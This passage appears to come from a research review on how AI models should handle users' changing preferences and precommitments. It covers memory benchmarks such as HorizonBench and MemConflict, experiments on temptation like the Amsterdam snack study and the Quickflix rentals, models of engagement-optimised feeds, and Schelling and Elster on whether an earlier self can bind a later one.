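Li and colleagues don't compare the ratings with periods in which nothing happened, so ordinary wavering may explain part of the 17.5%. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for reasons unrelated to the event, about 17.5% of events would still meet the definition. But an average of 2.2 ratings would then move per qualifying event, and the real average was 2.6. The large moves therefore cluster a little, either because events shift related preferences together or because some people filled in some surveys carelessly. Events that participants had delayed or cancelled,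 which Li and colleagues excluded, would make a useful comparison, and the dataset is public.

The 17.5% also includes both lasting and passing changes. Someone who has just come back from a hiking trip may love the outdoors for two weeks and then forget about it. Later surveys covered the same preferences, so the data could show how many of the changes lasted, but Li and colleagues don't report this.

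The participants also may not represent people who use assistants. All but one were known to be between 18 and 39, and 139 of the 160 worked in data annotation or AI training. They do, however, closely resemble the people whose judgments train reward models.

### Interests that last and interests that fade

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, studied behavior instead of ratings. They used more than a million social media engagements over 30 days, including likes, saves and skipped posts, and sorted 1,554 sustained interests by how engagement with them changed. In 77% of cases the user kept returning to the topic, in 13% the interest faded, in 8% a new interest grew, and in 1% the interest was a short burst.

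People's interests are probably less steady than this suggests. Jiang and colleagues kept a preference only if the record supported it repeatedly. An explicit action, such as a like, earned one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, earned half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term one, such as an interest in a planned trip, needed only three. Many brief interests would therefore never have qualified as long-term preferences.

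Each "user" is also a composite of several people. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each synthetic user's history from the pool. An interest that seems to fade may have belonged to one person whose activity happened to be drawn less often later on.

Preferences can also vary with the situation while the person stays the same. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure this kind of variation using three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users. GPT-4o answered personality questionnaires as if it were the author of each post, which gave 26 scores for traits, values, motives and attitudes to risk. Harry and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation came from stable differences between people:

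share between people = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

Here the trait is a person's usual level, the state is how far the context moves them from it, and the error is measurement inaccuracy. Differences between people made up 26% to 28% of the variation, depending on the scoring method, and the other 72% to 74% was within people.

The within-person share includes measurement error, so it does not show that people are three-quarters changeable. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a follow-up, makes this point explicitly. The error may be very large. Harry and colleagues scored each post in two ways, and on individual scales the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. If the two methods are equally reliable and make independent errors, only about 6% of the variation in a score reflects something both methods detect.

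Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain their result, partly because the within-person share was almost the same on all 26 scales. But the scoring procedure could also have produced this uniformity. The two methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a post's profile, with a correlation of 0.71, though some of that agreement may come from features that all posts share. Also, the scores describe personality and values, not choices between options.

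Older research supports the general idea. Harry and Feng cite three decades of personality research which found that one person's behavior varies more between situations than people vary from one another. One theory from this work describes a trait as a spread of states around a stable level. Similarly, the takeaway user could order in about once a week, and more often when work is bad, without having changed their mind about anything.

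### A change that the user never states

Users don't always say when their preferences change. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether a model can infer a user's new preference from events in their life. A program sets each simulated user's preferences, so the right answer is always known. Life events sometimes change several related preferences at once, and a language model writes six months of conversations to match. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, though later conversations may show it. The test has 4,245 questions about 360 users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens.

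In one history, a restaurant owner, Mei Ling Chen, talks to the assistant after a breakup in September and says she likes its stories and imagery. During the autumn her restaurant has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and the program changes her preferred support from stories to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose from five replies: a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, a three-step plan for the debate, some reflective questions, a list of quick tips, and sympathetic reassurance. All five suit the occasion, but the plan is correct because it fits her current preference, while the story fits what she wanted in September.

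People can usually infer a person's new preference from an event such as a fire or an award, at least when they are shown the right event. Li and colleagues tested this by showing three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asking them to pick the new preference from five options. Across 60 questions, the majority picked the intended preference 86.7% of the time, and all three did so 70% of the time.

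The 25 models in the main test did much worse. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the full history, so the answer that looks best at first is usually wrong.

If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would follow the outdated preference. All 25 models exceeded that figure, but the average was only slightly higher, at 29.2%. The models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had nothing to do with change. When Li and colleagues included easier questions, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, and 54.3% of the mistakes followed the outdated preference. Sticking to an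 old preference may therefore explain more of the mistakes on ordinary questions than on the hardest ones.

Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help models. It came up more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories, but in two of the three sets of questions, models were less accurate on those histories than on histories where the old preference came up more often.

Newer models have since replaced most of the 25. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 on 200 questions about changed preferences:

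| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting a typical history from 117,000 tokens to about 5,300 didn't improve either score, so length isn't the main obstacle. When the user added one sentence saying that their preference had changed and what it was now, GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points and Gemini 4 gained 11.

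Li and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant sentence in which the user mentions clearing out an email inbox. This made no real difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4's accuracy by 4.6 points. Perhaps only half of Gemini 4's gain, then, came from learning about the change. GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong after the user stated the new preference outright.

### Why better search doesn't solve it

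Models detected every contradiction when Panda gave them the right passages. This suggested that better search would help assistants notice conflicts. But in HorizonBench, the relevant conversations often contain no explicit contradiction.

Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages chosen by one of four methods. Two methods chose messages by similar meaning, one by matching words, and one by how recent they were. All four lowered the accuracy of all five models tested this way. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Mem0 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with it and 19.3% with the full history.

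In the takeaway example, suppose the user mentions in February that they have started a job with evening shifts. A search for messages about takeaway will find the January rule but miss the new job, because the user didn't mention food in that message. In HorizonBench, the word-matching search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

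Taking notes didn't help either. Li and colleagues had the two newer models read the relevant conversations and write up to 400 words of notes. They told the models to record any preference that had changed and why, which a model can do only if it notices the change while reading. When the models answered from their notes, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4's from 58.0% to 42.0%.

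Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing whether assistants can separate a passing wish from a lasting one. They used preferences that should lapse without the user saying so, such as an interest in shipping a car or planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a written user profile that it kept revising, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0. Coding agents that searched the raw records did so in 37% to 40%. A memory about shipping a car will still match a question about cars long after the car has arrived. An assistant could avoid some of these mistakes by storing a likely end date with each short-term interest.

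### Updates, false contradictions and conditions

When a user makes two incompatible statements, an assistant has to work out how they are related. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, wrote long histories for 12 simulated users that contain three kinds of conflict. In a true update, the user's life changes, such as their job or where they live, and the later statement is correct. In a false contradiction, the history states a fixed fact, such as a birthplace, and later contradicts it, but the earlier statement is correct. In a conditional conflict, both statements are correct under different conditions, as when a user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

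Six memory systems answered questions about these histories, with these shares correct:

| Memory system | True updates | False contradictions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |

No system did well on all three. LangMem was the best at true updates and the worst at conditional preferences, perhaps because a system that is quick to merge and revise memories loses track of when each preference applies. It would then treat "milk in the evening" as a replacement for "coffee in the morning". For the takeaway user, the same error could turn "yes, after late shifts" into "yes".

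Finding the right memory didn't guarantee a correct answer. For true updates, LangMem had the correct memory among its top three results 78% of the time but answered correctly only 50% of the time. Every system did worse when the conflicting statements were 20 to 25 conversations apart than when they were five to ten apart. The systems that needed a language model all used a small GPT-5 model, so stronger models would probably score higher.

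Remembering when a preference applies seems to be much easier than acting on it. The high scores for conditions come from questions in which Tao and colleagues name a preference and ask when it applies, so the system has to remember that the user drinks milk in the evening but doesn't have to notice that it is evening now. In the simulated car described earlier, the assistant had to act on a preference at the right moment, and Mem0 scored lowest on preferences with conditions.

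In the false contradictions, two statements disagree about something that can't change, such as a person's birthplace, so an assistant can tell that one is wrong but not which. Tao and colleagues count the earlier statement as correct because they wrote the histories that way. In the simulated car, a later statement could correct an earlier error, and then the assistant was supposed to trust the later one. Real users sometimes introduce errors and sometimes correct them, so neither rule works without some clue about why the statement changed. Only the conditional conflicts involve preferences, so the other two columns are indirect evidence about users who change their minds.

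### When to leave a valid preference alone

A preference can be current and still not apply to a particular request. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests models on this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. The situations vary in details such as who else is present, how much time there is and what the user can afford.

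In one pair of situations, a user at a market asks what to order, and their stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. In the first situation, they have plenty of credit on their wristband, so they should get the hand-poured coffee. In the second, they have only enough credit for the self-service urn. When given a list of replies for the second situation, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

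The eight models handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs when choosing from a list, but in only 4% to 18% when writing their own answers. In 71% to 92% of the pairs with written answers, they used the preference in both situations. The two tasks are scored differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the models clearly have a strong tendency to use whatever preference they are given.

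Stricter instructions helped somewhat. When Lu and colleagues told models that a preference can be true but not apply, the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%, and its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing from a list, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

Some of the "wrong" answers are debatable. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait rather than drink from an urn. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each possible situation without committing to either, though that may be a good answer when an assistant isn't sure what the user wants. But two annotators agreed almost completely about when the preference should apply in a sample of 200 pairs, so such disputes probably don't explain most of the failures.

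### Consequences for the four positions

HorizonBench raises a problem for the view that assistants should follow the latest stated preference, because that statement may be out of date. If someone last mentioned takeaway in January and changed jobs in February, their preference may have changed without their telling the assistant. Benchmarks that treat the newest statement as correct can't detect when an assistant follows an outdated preference. Following the latest statement still works well for direct requests, such as asking for noodles tonight, because the assistant has little to infer.

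The case for asking looks stronger, because models handle a stated change better than an implied one, and a question gets the user to state it. A life event is also a natural time to ask something like "Now that you're on evening shifts, do you still want the weekday rule?" But most such questions would reveal no change. In Li and colleagues' survey, 17.5% of events counted, and in those an average of 2.6 out of six ratings moved by a large amount. Large moves therefore made up only about 8% of the ratings that participants had linked to an event. One question about everything the new job might affect would be better than a separate question about each preference.

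Given the same 8%, an assistant that inferred a new preference every time something relevant happened would be wrong far more often than right. HorizonBench's questions about changed preferences can't reveal this mistake, because the preference really did change in every one of them. The annotators' success shows that a life event can carry enough information to infer a preference, and Gemini 4's lead over GPT-6 Astra suggests that models can get much better at using it. But none of these benchmarks is designed to test temptation, so a high score on any of them wouldn't show that an assistant can tell a changed mind from a lapse.

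Scores like these are weak evidence of whether people have settled preferences, because Li and colleagues' program gives each simulated user exactly one current value for every preference, and Tao and colleagues make sure that each question has one correct answer. The ratings from real people don't answer the question either. After about 70% of events, several ratings had moved by at least a point, which could happen because people partly make up their answers on the spot or because new experiences change them a little.

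## Do people stand by their aspirations? Evidence from delayed choices and recommenders

Psychologists and economists have tested for temptation, which memory benchmarks don't do, by having people choose twice, once well in advance and once when the time comes. If people are only inconsistent, as annotators often are, their choices should change in both directions. If they are tempted, most changes should be towards whatever is more enjoyable straight away.

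### Fruit next week, chocolate today

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, insurance companies, shops and a hospital. Each person chose a snack to receive in a week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later the researchers came back and asked each person which snack they wanted right now. They didn't mention the earlier choice and said people could have any snack they liked.

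The researchers visited either straight after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people were hungry. This gave four groups of 50:

| Hungry when planning | Hungry when eating | Planned fruit | Switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack | Switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 69% | 0% |
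| No | No | 74% | 62% | 8% |

The percentages in the two switching columns are out of the people who first made each choice. Across all four groups, 99 people planned to have fruit, and about 70 of them switched. Of the 101 who planned to have an unhealthy snack, only about five switched. If people had simply wavered at random, far more would have switched to fruit.

Misjudging future hunger can't be the only reason people abandon their plans. Two of the groups were in the same state of hunger on both occasions, and most of their members who had planned to eat fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they feel it as they make the promise, but they are willing to demand self-control of themselves next week and not today.

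Appetite affected the plans too. People who were hungry when they planned were about 20 percentage points less likely to pick fruit for the same time the following week. This is a problem for the view that the advance choice is the considered one. If the takeaway user made the January rule after a large lunch, being full may partly explain the rule.

The gap between plans and choices also varies by group. Laibson's (2010) lecture slides, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, summarize the experiment as 74% choosing fruit for next week and 70% choosing chocolate for today. Those figures match only the group that had just eaten lunch both times. In the group that was hungry both times, 22% planned to have fruit and about 8% took it.

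About 29% of the people who had planned to eat fruit took it, compared with 5% of the others. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that planning to eat well helps a little, even if people often fail. They may be right, since many participants said they felt they should take the snack they had first chosen. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to make a plan, and people who plan to eat fruit probably like it more, which could also explain the difference.

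The experiment ended when participants got their snack, so we don't know how many of the 70 regretted switching. Someone who drops a plan may still endorse it or may be glad to have dropped it.

### Highbrow films for later

Films offer a similar choice between something worthwhile and something easy. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose between highbrow and lowbrow films, either several at once or one at a time. People who picked several at once, and so would have to wait to see some of them, chose more highbrow films. A second experiment found the same pattern when people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw.

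According to Laibson, participants chose from 24 films, including *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and *Schindler's List*. When choosing for the same evening, 66% picked a lowbrow film, compared with 37% for a later date and 29% for the latest date.

Present bias is only part of the explanation. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman also predicted and found that people pick a more varied mix when they choose several things at once. Someone who has already chosen a comedy may add *Schindler's List* for a change of mood. People often add several films to a watchlist in one sitting, so a streaming service that compares watchlists with what its customers watch each night would probably overestimate their present bias.

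The researchers end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. Their experiments can't settle that, because they show that the two ways give different results but not which result served people better.

### Rented films left unwatched

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tested the same idea outside the laboratory. They used records of 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, between March and June 2006. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted and could have three at home at a time, with no late fees. They therefore chose films for the list in advance, then decided on the night which of the three discs to watch.

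The researchers had 145 American volunteers rate how far films were "should" films, which offer mostly long-term benefits, and how far they were "want" films, which offer mostly immediate ones. They used 500 rated films that Quickflix also stocked to build a formula that predicted the ratings from features such as genre and age, then applied it to the company's whole library of 17,258 films. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 war documentary, was the most extreme "should" film, and *Alien vs. Predator* was close to the "want" extreme.

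Customers kept "should" films only slightly longer. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Rentals lasted 12 days on average.

Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other, and counted how often the customer returned the second film before the first. This happened in 13.3% of pairs when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and in 11.3% when it was less of one. If the lower rate reflects ordinary changes of plan, the conflict between worthy and enjoyable films accounts for only the extra two percentage points, or about 120 of the 1,478 reversals.

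The true effect is probably larger than the measured one. Some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived, so they could not reverse the order. The formula also explained only 44% of the variation in the average ratings, and it gave each film the same score for every customer, although a military historian might watch *Kokoda Frontline* for fun. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. Still, when the researchers analyzed customers one by one, only 55% showed the expected pattern in how long they kept films, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

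A customer might also have a good reason to keep a documentary for longer, such as waiting for an evening when they aren't tired. To test for this, Milkman and colleagues checked whether the gap changed as customers rented more films. It shrank, which they take as evidence that customers were learning to control a bias, since people wouldn't unlearn a sensible habit. Experienced customers may have come closer to living up to their aspirations by watching their documentaries sooner. But they may instead have given up those aspirations and stopped ordering the documentaries they were unlikely to watch.

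Commenters on *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004), a blog post about the same problem at an American rental company, described both responses. Several had cancelled their subscriptions because worthy films were piling up at home. One subscriber kept no more than one "virtue" film in the house at a time and watched far more of them than before joining. Another had put their eight-year-old daughter in charge of the list and now returned the discs quickly.

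### Why longer sessions can leave users worse off

A DVD company earns nothing extra when a customer watches a film, but a social media feed chooses what to show next based on what keeps people watching. If people often pick things they wish they hadn't, the feed will show them more of the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues show how this can happen even if the platform cares only about its users' welfare. In their model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and sees one item at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user automatically moves on to the next item. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app.

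Four numbers describe the situation. The average value of an item to the reflective system is v, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time. After each item, q is the probability that the reflective system still wants more. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive system is p, which the paper calls "moreishness". For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

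session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

benefit to the user = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the part after the reflective system is satisfied, when the impulsive system keeps the user scrolling. During that part, the user gains nothing and loses W with every item.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective system then wants ten items on average, and each is worth 0.5 more than the alternative. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are:

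| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the session would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the reflective system doesn't open the app. To the platform, engagement seems to climb steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on this path the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user a benefit of zero.

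Now suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93. The average session again lasts 15 items, but this time the user gains 7.5. The platform therefore can't tell from session length whether it has made the user happier or wiped out the whole benefit. An independent developer who wanted to help, for example with a browser plug-in that reorders the feed, would have the same problem if they could see only what users clicked.

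Return visits contain some extra information, because the reflective system controls them. In this model, though, a user returns whenever the benefit is above zero, so a return visit shows that the app is better than nothing, but not how much better.

More moreish content can be better for the user. A funny science video may be both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile than a dull one. Suppose the value of an item rises with its moreishness p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.9 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, with sessions of 11 items and a benefit of 6. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, at almost 19 items, but the benefit is again zero. A platform that pursues engagement therefore also helps its users up to a point, but it can't tell from the session data where that point is.

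The model counts relaxing as a benefit when somebody's reflective system wants it. If that system wants half an hour of silly videos after work, those videos have a high v, and any harm comes from watching for longer than half an hour.

### What it costs to retrain a feed

Users who know that a feed learns from their behavior can steer it by skipping the videos they wish they didn't like. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort.

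In this model, the reflective system decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive system determines how long the user spends on it. The algorithm is designed to maximize that time. Suppose celebrity gossip holds a user for ten minutes on average and science videos hold them for four, although the user gets more out of the science. If the user opens everything, recommending gossip always yields more time on average. Recommending science yields more only if the user opens gossip less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten minutes is four minutes.

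Users get some benefit from gossip, so they lose something by refusing it. Suppose a gossip item is worth 2 to the user and a science video is worth 5. A user who refuses 60% of the gossip loses an average of 1.2 per gossip item offered. If the feed takes ten items to adjust, the user loses 12 before anything improves. After that they gain 3 per item, so they need four more items to make up the loss.

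Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical planning horizon, which can be long. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm towards what they value, while the algorithm in effect steers the rest towards its own objective. The feed's starting guess about a user depends on what people in general watch, so somebody with unusual interests has to work harder to stand out from people who really do want gossip.

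This result assumes that users know how the algorithm will respond, which real users can only guess. Real users may also find it harder to refuse an item than the model assumes. The model gives the reflective system full control over whether to open an item, but many apps play the next video automatically.

Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button with no other use, can greatly shorten the critical horizon. Users can then show that they don't want an item without giving up as much. A "not interested" button could work this way if the platform acts on it.

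One of the paper's examples complicates the idea of retraining. A user wants calm music while working but loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Later, when relaxing, the same user wants to hear that singer for hours. The user doesn't aspire to stop liking the singer. If the system learned from skips at work to avoid the songs permanently, it would wrongly treat a preference with an unstated condition as a general one.

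### Recommending what people would ideally choose

A platform could instead ask people what they would ideally like and recommend that. Khambatta and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. Their systems recommended content in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or their ideal ones. People who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, were more likely to consider their time well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service.

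The combination would affect how companies respond. An advertising-funded platform loses money when people click less, at least in the short run, while a subscription platform could benefit from users who think the service is worth more. A platform that measured only clicks would have judged the ideal recommendations to be worse.

This is good evidence that people welcome help with their aspirations, but it only covers their reactions to an experiment. Participants may have felt some pressure to approve of content that matched ideals they had just described. Their approval also may not last, since the Quickflix customers were presumably pleased with their documentaries when they added them to the list. A trial lasting several months could show whether people keep reading the recommended articles or switch to another app that gives them what they click on.

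An experiment with television avoids part of this problem. Stanca, Gui and Gallucci let people switch freely between programs during a simulated evening of viewing. One program included a violent verbal confrontation, which the researchers cut for some participants while keeping everything else the same. People watched more of the program when it included the confrontation, but they weren't more satisfied with it. A wish to give respectable answers can't easily explain this, because nobody had to say which kind of program they approved of, and any general tendency to give such answers would have affected both groups.

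The study of divisive content cited earlier, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, used real Twitter feeds from early 2023. For each participant, the researchers compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen with the most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, showed more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Participants said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They also didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them, so on politics it did a poor job of giving people what they said they wanted.

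The researchers then reordered the tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility but also risked reinforcing echo chambers, because people tended to want tweets from their own side. These stated preferences aren't necessarily aspirations, since a person may not want to see opponents' arguments tonight and still think they ought to read more of them.

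### How much social media use is a failure of self-control?

The film and snack experiments show that people depart from their plans, but a designer also needs to know how much of their online activity people would undo if they could. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated this in 2022 with an experiment on about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some participants a tool to limit their own future screen time, and temporarily paid others to use social media less.

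People who could set limits used their phones substantially less, even though the limits were optional. A person without self-control problems would have little reason to set them. The payments still affected people's use after they ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about half an hour a day for somebody who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps.

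The estimate depends on the model's assumption that the amount people want in advance is the right amount and any extra is a problem. If the estimate is roughly right, people would still choose most of their social media use beforehand, and a platform that treated all engagement as addiction would usually be wrong. But 31% is far too large a share to dismiss. It is also an average, and the model of moreish content suggests that the share could differ a great deal between, say, a cooking channel and an endless feed of short videos.

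Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media for a while seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. If every minute on social media had been worth more to those users than the alternative, stopping should have made them less happy.

### Three doubts about ideals

People may state ideals because they sound good. Few people would tell a researcher that they aspire to watch more celebrity gossip. An algorithm that took such statements literally would recommend documentaries and long policy articles to everyone, and most people would stop using it.

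The delayed-choice experiments are less open to this doubt than surveys. In Amsterdam, people picked both snacks in front of a researcher, so a wish to look healthy should have affected both choices. They also expected to get whatever they picked the first time, so that choice was more than a statement of values. In another experiment that Laibson describes, very thirsty people chose between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes. About 60% took the smaller amount, but only 30% did when the researchers pushed both options back by 20 minutes. The choices reversed even though waiting five minutes for more juice wouldn't impress anyone.

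People also spend money on their aspirations. Laibson notes that *Foreign Affairs* sells disproportionately by subscription and *People*, a celebrity magazine, at newsstands. Some of those copies of *Foreign Affairs* may go unread, just as the documentaries went unwatched. Paying for a subscription shows that the aspiration is sincere, but the subscriber may still prefer having the magazine to reading it.

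A second doubt is whether choosing pleasure is a failure of will. *Remedying Hyperopia*, whose title refers to excessive farsightedness, traces the idea that virtue should come before vice back to the ancient Greeks. It also points out that much research on self-control assumes people regret their vices and are better off in the long run if they choose work over leisure. If researchers label a chocolate bar a vice before the experiment begins, a participant who switches to one looks weak-willed, whatever they think of the choice afterwards.

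The labels are especially doubtful for films. A reader whose email Farrell published pointed out that lowbrow films do viewers about as little harm as highbrow ones, apart perhaps from wasting some time. Cigarettes damage a smoker's lungs, but someone who watches *Alien vs. Predator* instead of *Schindler's List* loses an evening and can still watch *Schindler's List* tomorrow. The "should" scores in the Quickflix study came from people who didn't know the customers, so they measure what people generally consider worthwhile. An individual customer may not accept that standard for their own viewing.

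The better test is whether the person would later disown the choice. By that test, the evidence is stronger for social media than for snacks or films. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let participants set their own limits, so the participants chose the standard themselves. Khambatta and colleagues likewise used each person's own ideals as the standard. Neither the snack experiment nor the Quickflix study measured how people later felt about their choices.

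The third doubt is about the effect on everyone else. A feed that gives people the political content they say they want may be more pleasant but also more one-sided. Users might be happy with that, so asking them about their ideals won't necessarily fix it. A society may want its citizens to come across opposing views even if few would ask for this, but that is a political argument, and a platform that acts on it is no longer simply serving its users' preferences.

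### Telling a feed what to show

Several platforms now let people describe in words what they want to see. In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which lists the topics the app has inferred from a person's behavior on its short-video feed and lets them add topics they want to see more or less of. Threads, another Meta app, introduced Dear Algo in February 2026. Users write a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want, and their feed adjusts for three days.

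Writing a request takes much less effort than skipping videos and hoping that the recommendations change, and it lets somebody with unusual interests say so in a sentence. But in Shirali's model, refusing to open an item both signals what the user wants and makes the unwanted item less profitable to recommend. A written request does only the first. An algorithm designed to maximize viewing time will tend to keep recommending gossip to somebody who asks for less of it but still watches it for ten minutes whenever it appears, so somebody at the company has to decide that the request counts.

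The three-day limit suits a passing wish, such as following a tournament, better than an aspiration. A user who wanted fewer political arguments all year would have to ask about 120 times, and remember to do so on the evenings when an argument was most tempting. Because the request is public, people may also ask for what they want their followers to think they read, which again raises the doubt about whether people state ideals for show.

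To learn whether these controls help, and not just how many people use them, researchers could honor the requests of some users, chosen at random, and delay the change for others. After a month, they could ask both groups whether their time had been well spent and whether they still agreed with their requests. They could also ask at different times of day, since the Amsterdam experiment suggests that a request typed after lunch may differ from one typed at midnight.

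A platform also needs a rule for when a user's clicks conflict with their stated request. Suppose a user writes "less celebrity gossip" on Sunday and then taps on three gossip videos on Monday night. If the feed follows the latest evidence, Monday's taps cancel Sunday's request just when the user needs it. A feed would do better to put explicit instructions ahead of implicit ones, as in the commentary on OpenAI's Model Spec. Temptation would show up in the clicks, so they are poor evidence that the user has withdrawn the request. The user could still search for gossip, watch as much of it as they liked, and cancel the request by saying so.

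## Can an earlier preference bind a later one?

Clicks are weak evidence that somebody has withdrawn a request, but the takeaway user does more than click. In January they told the assistant plainly not to let them order takeaway, and now, at 10 pm, they explicitly say they want noodles. Precommitments like this are the hardest case for following the latest preference, because the person foresaw the later wish and asked somebody to refuse it.

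In the classic example, from Homer, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the deadly song of the Sirens. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Few people think the crew should have untied him when he begged. It is less clear how far that judgment extends to ordinary cravings, such as one for noodles.

### Which self should win?

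The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes this problem from ordinary changes of mood. Most people who expect to want a late film tonight will make sure their hotel room has a television. Some instead ask for a room without one, to keep themselves from acting on that later preference.

Schelling's main example is a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what will happen if they stop, but he begs them to stop anyway. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right, since Ahab would thank them later. He later doubted that the thanks prove anything, because they come from a man no longer in pain, just as my gratitude wouldn't show that you were right to hurt a stranger to save my life.

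Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against years of life, even for himself, and that when he sides with the sailors he is simply taking sides. He notices the same bias in smaller cases. He is sure people should get up when the alarm rings, but he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say.

According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), observed that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, which cares only about the present episode. Elster proposed choosing between them on this basis, treating the difference as a reason to regard the planner as the authentic self.

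Elster's test favors the January user over someone who just wants dinner. It gives a different result if the March user says, "Delete that rule, I'm never going back to it", because that user is also planning. The test may therefore help distinguish temptation from a change of mind, though a tempted person can also delete a rule. Schelling is less sure that there is one authentic self. He thinks both may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to be fair to two selves with opposite needs.

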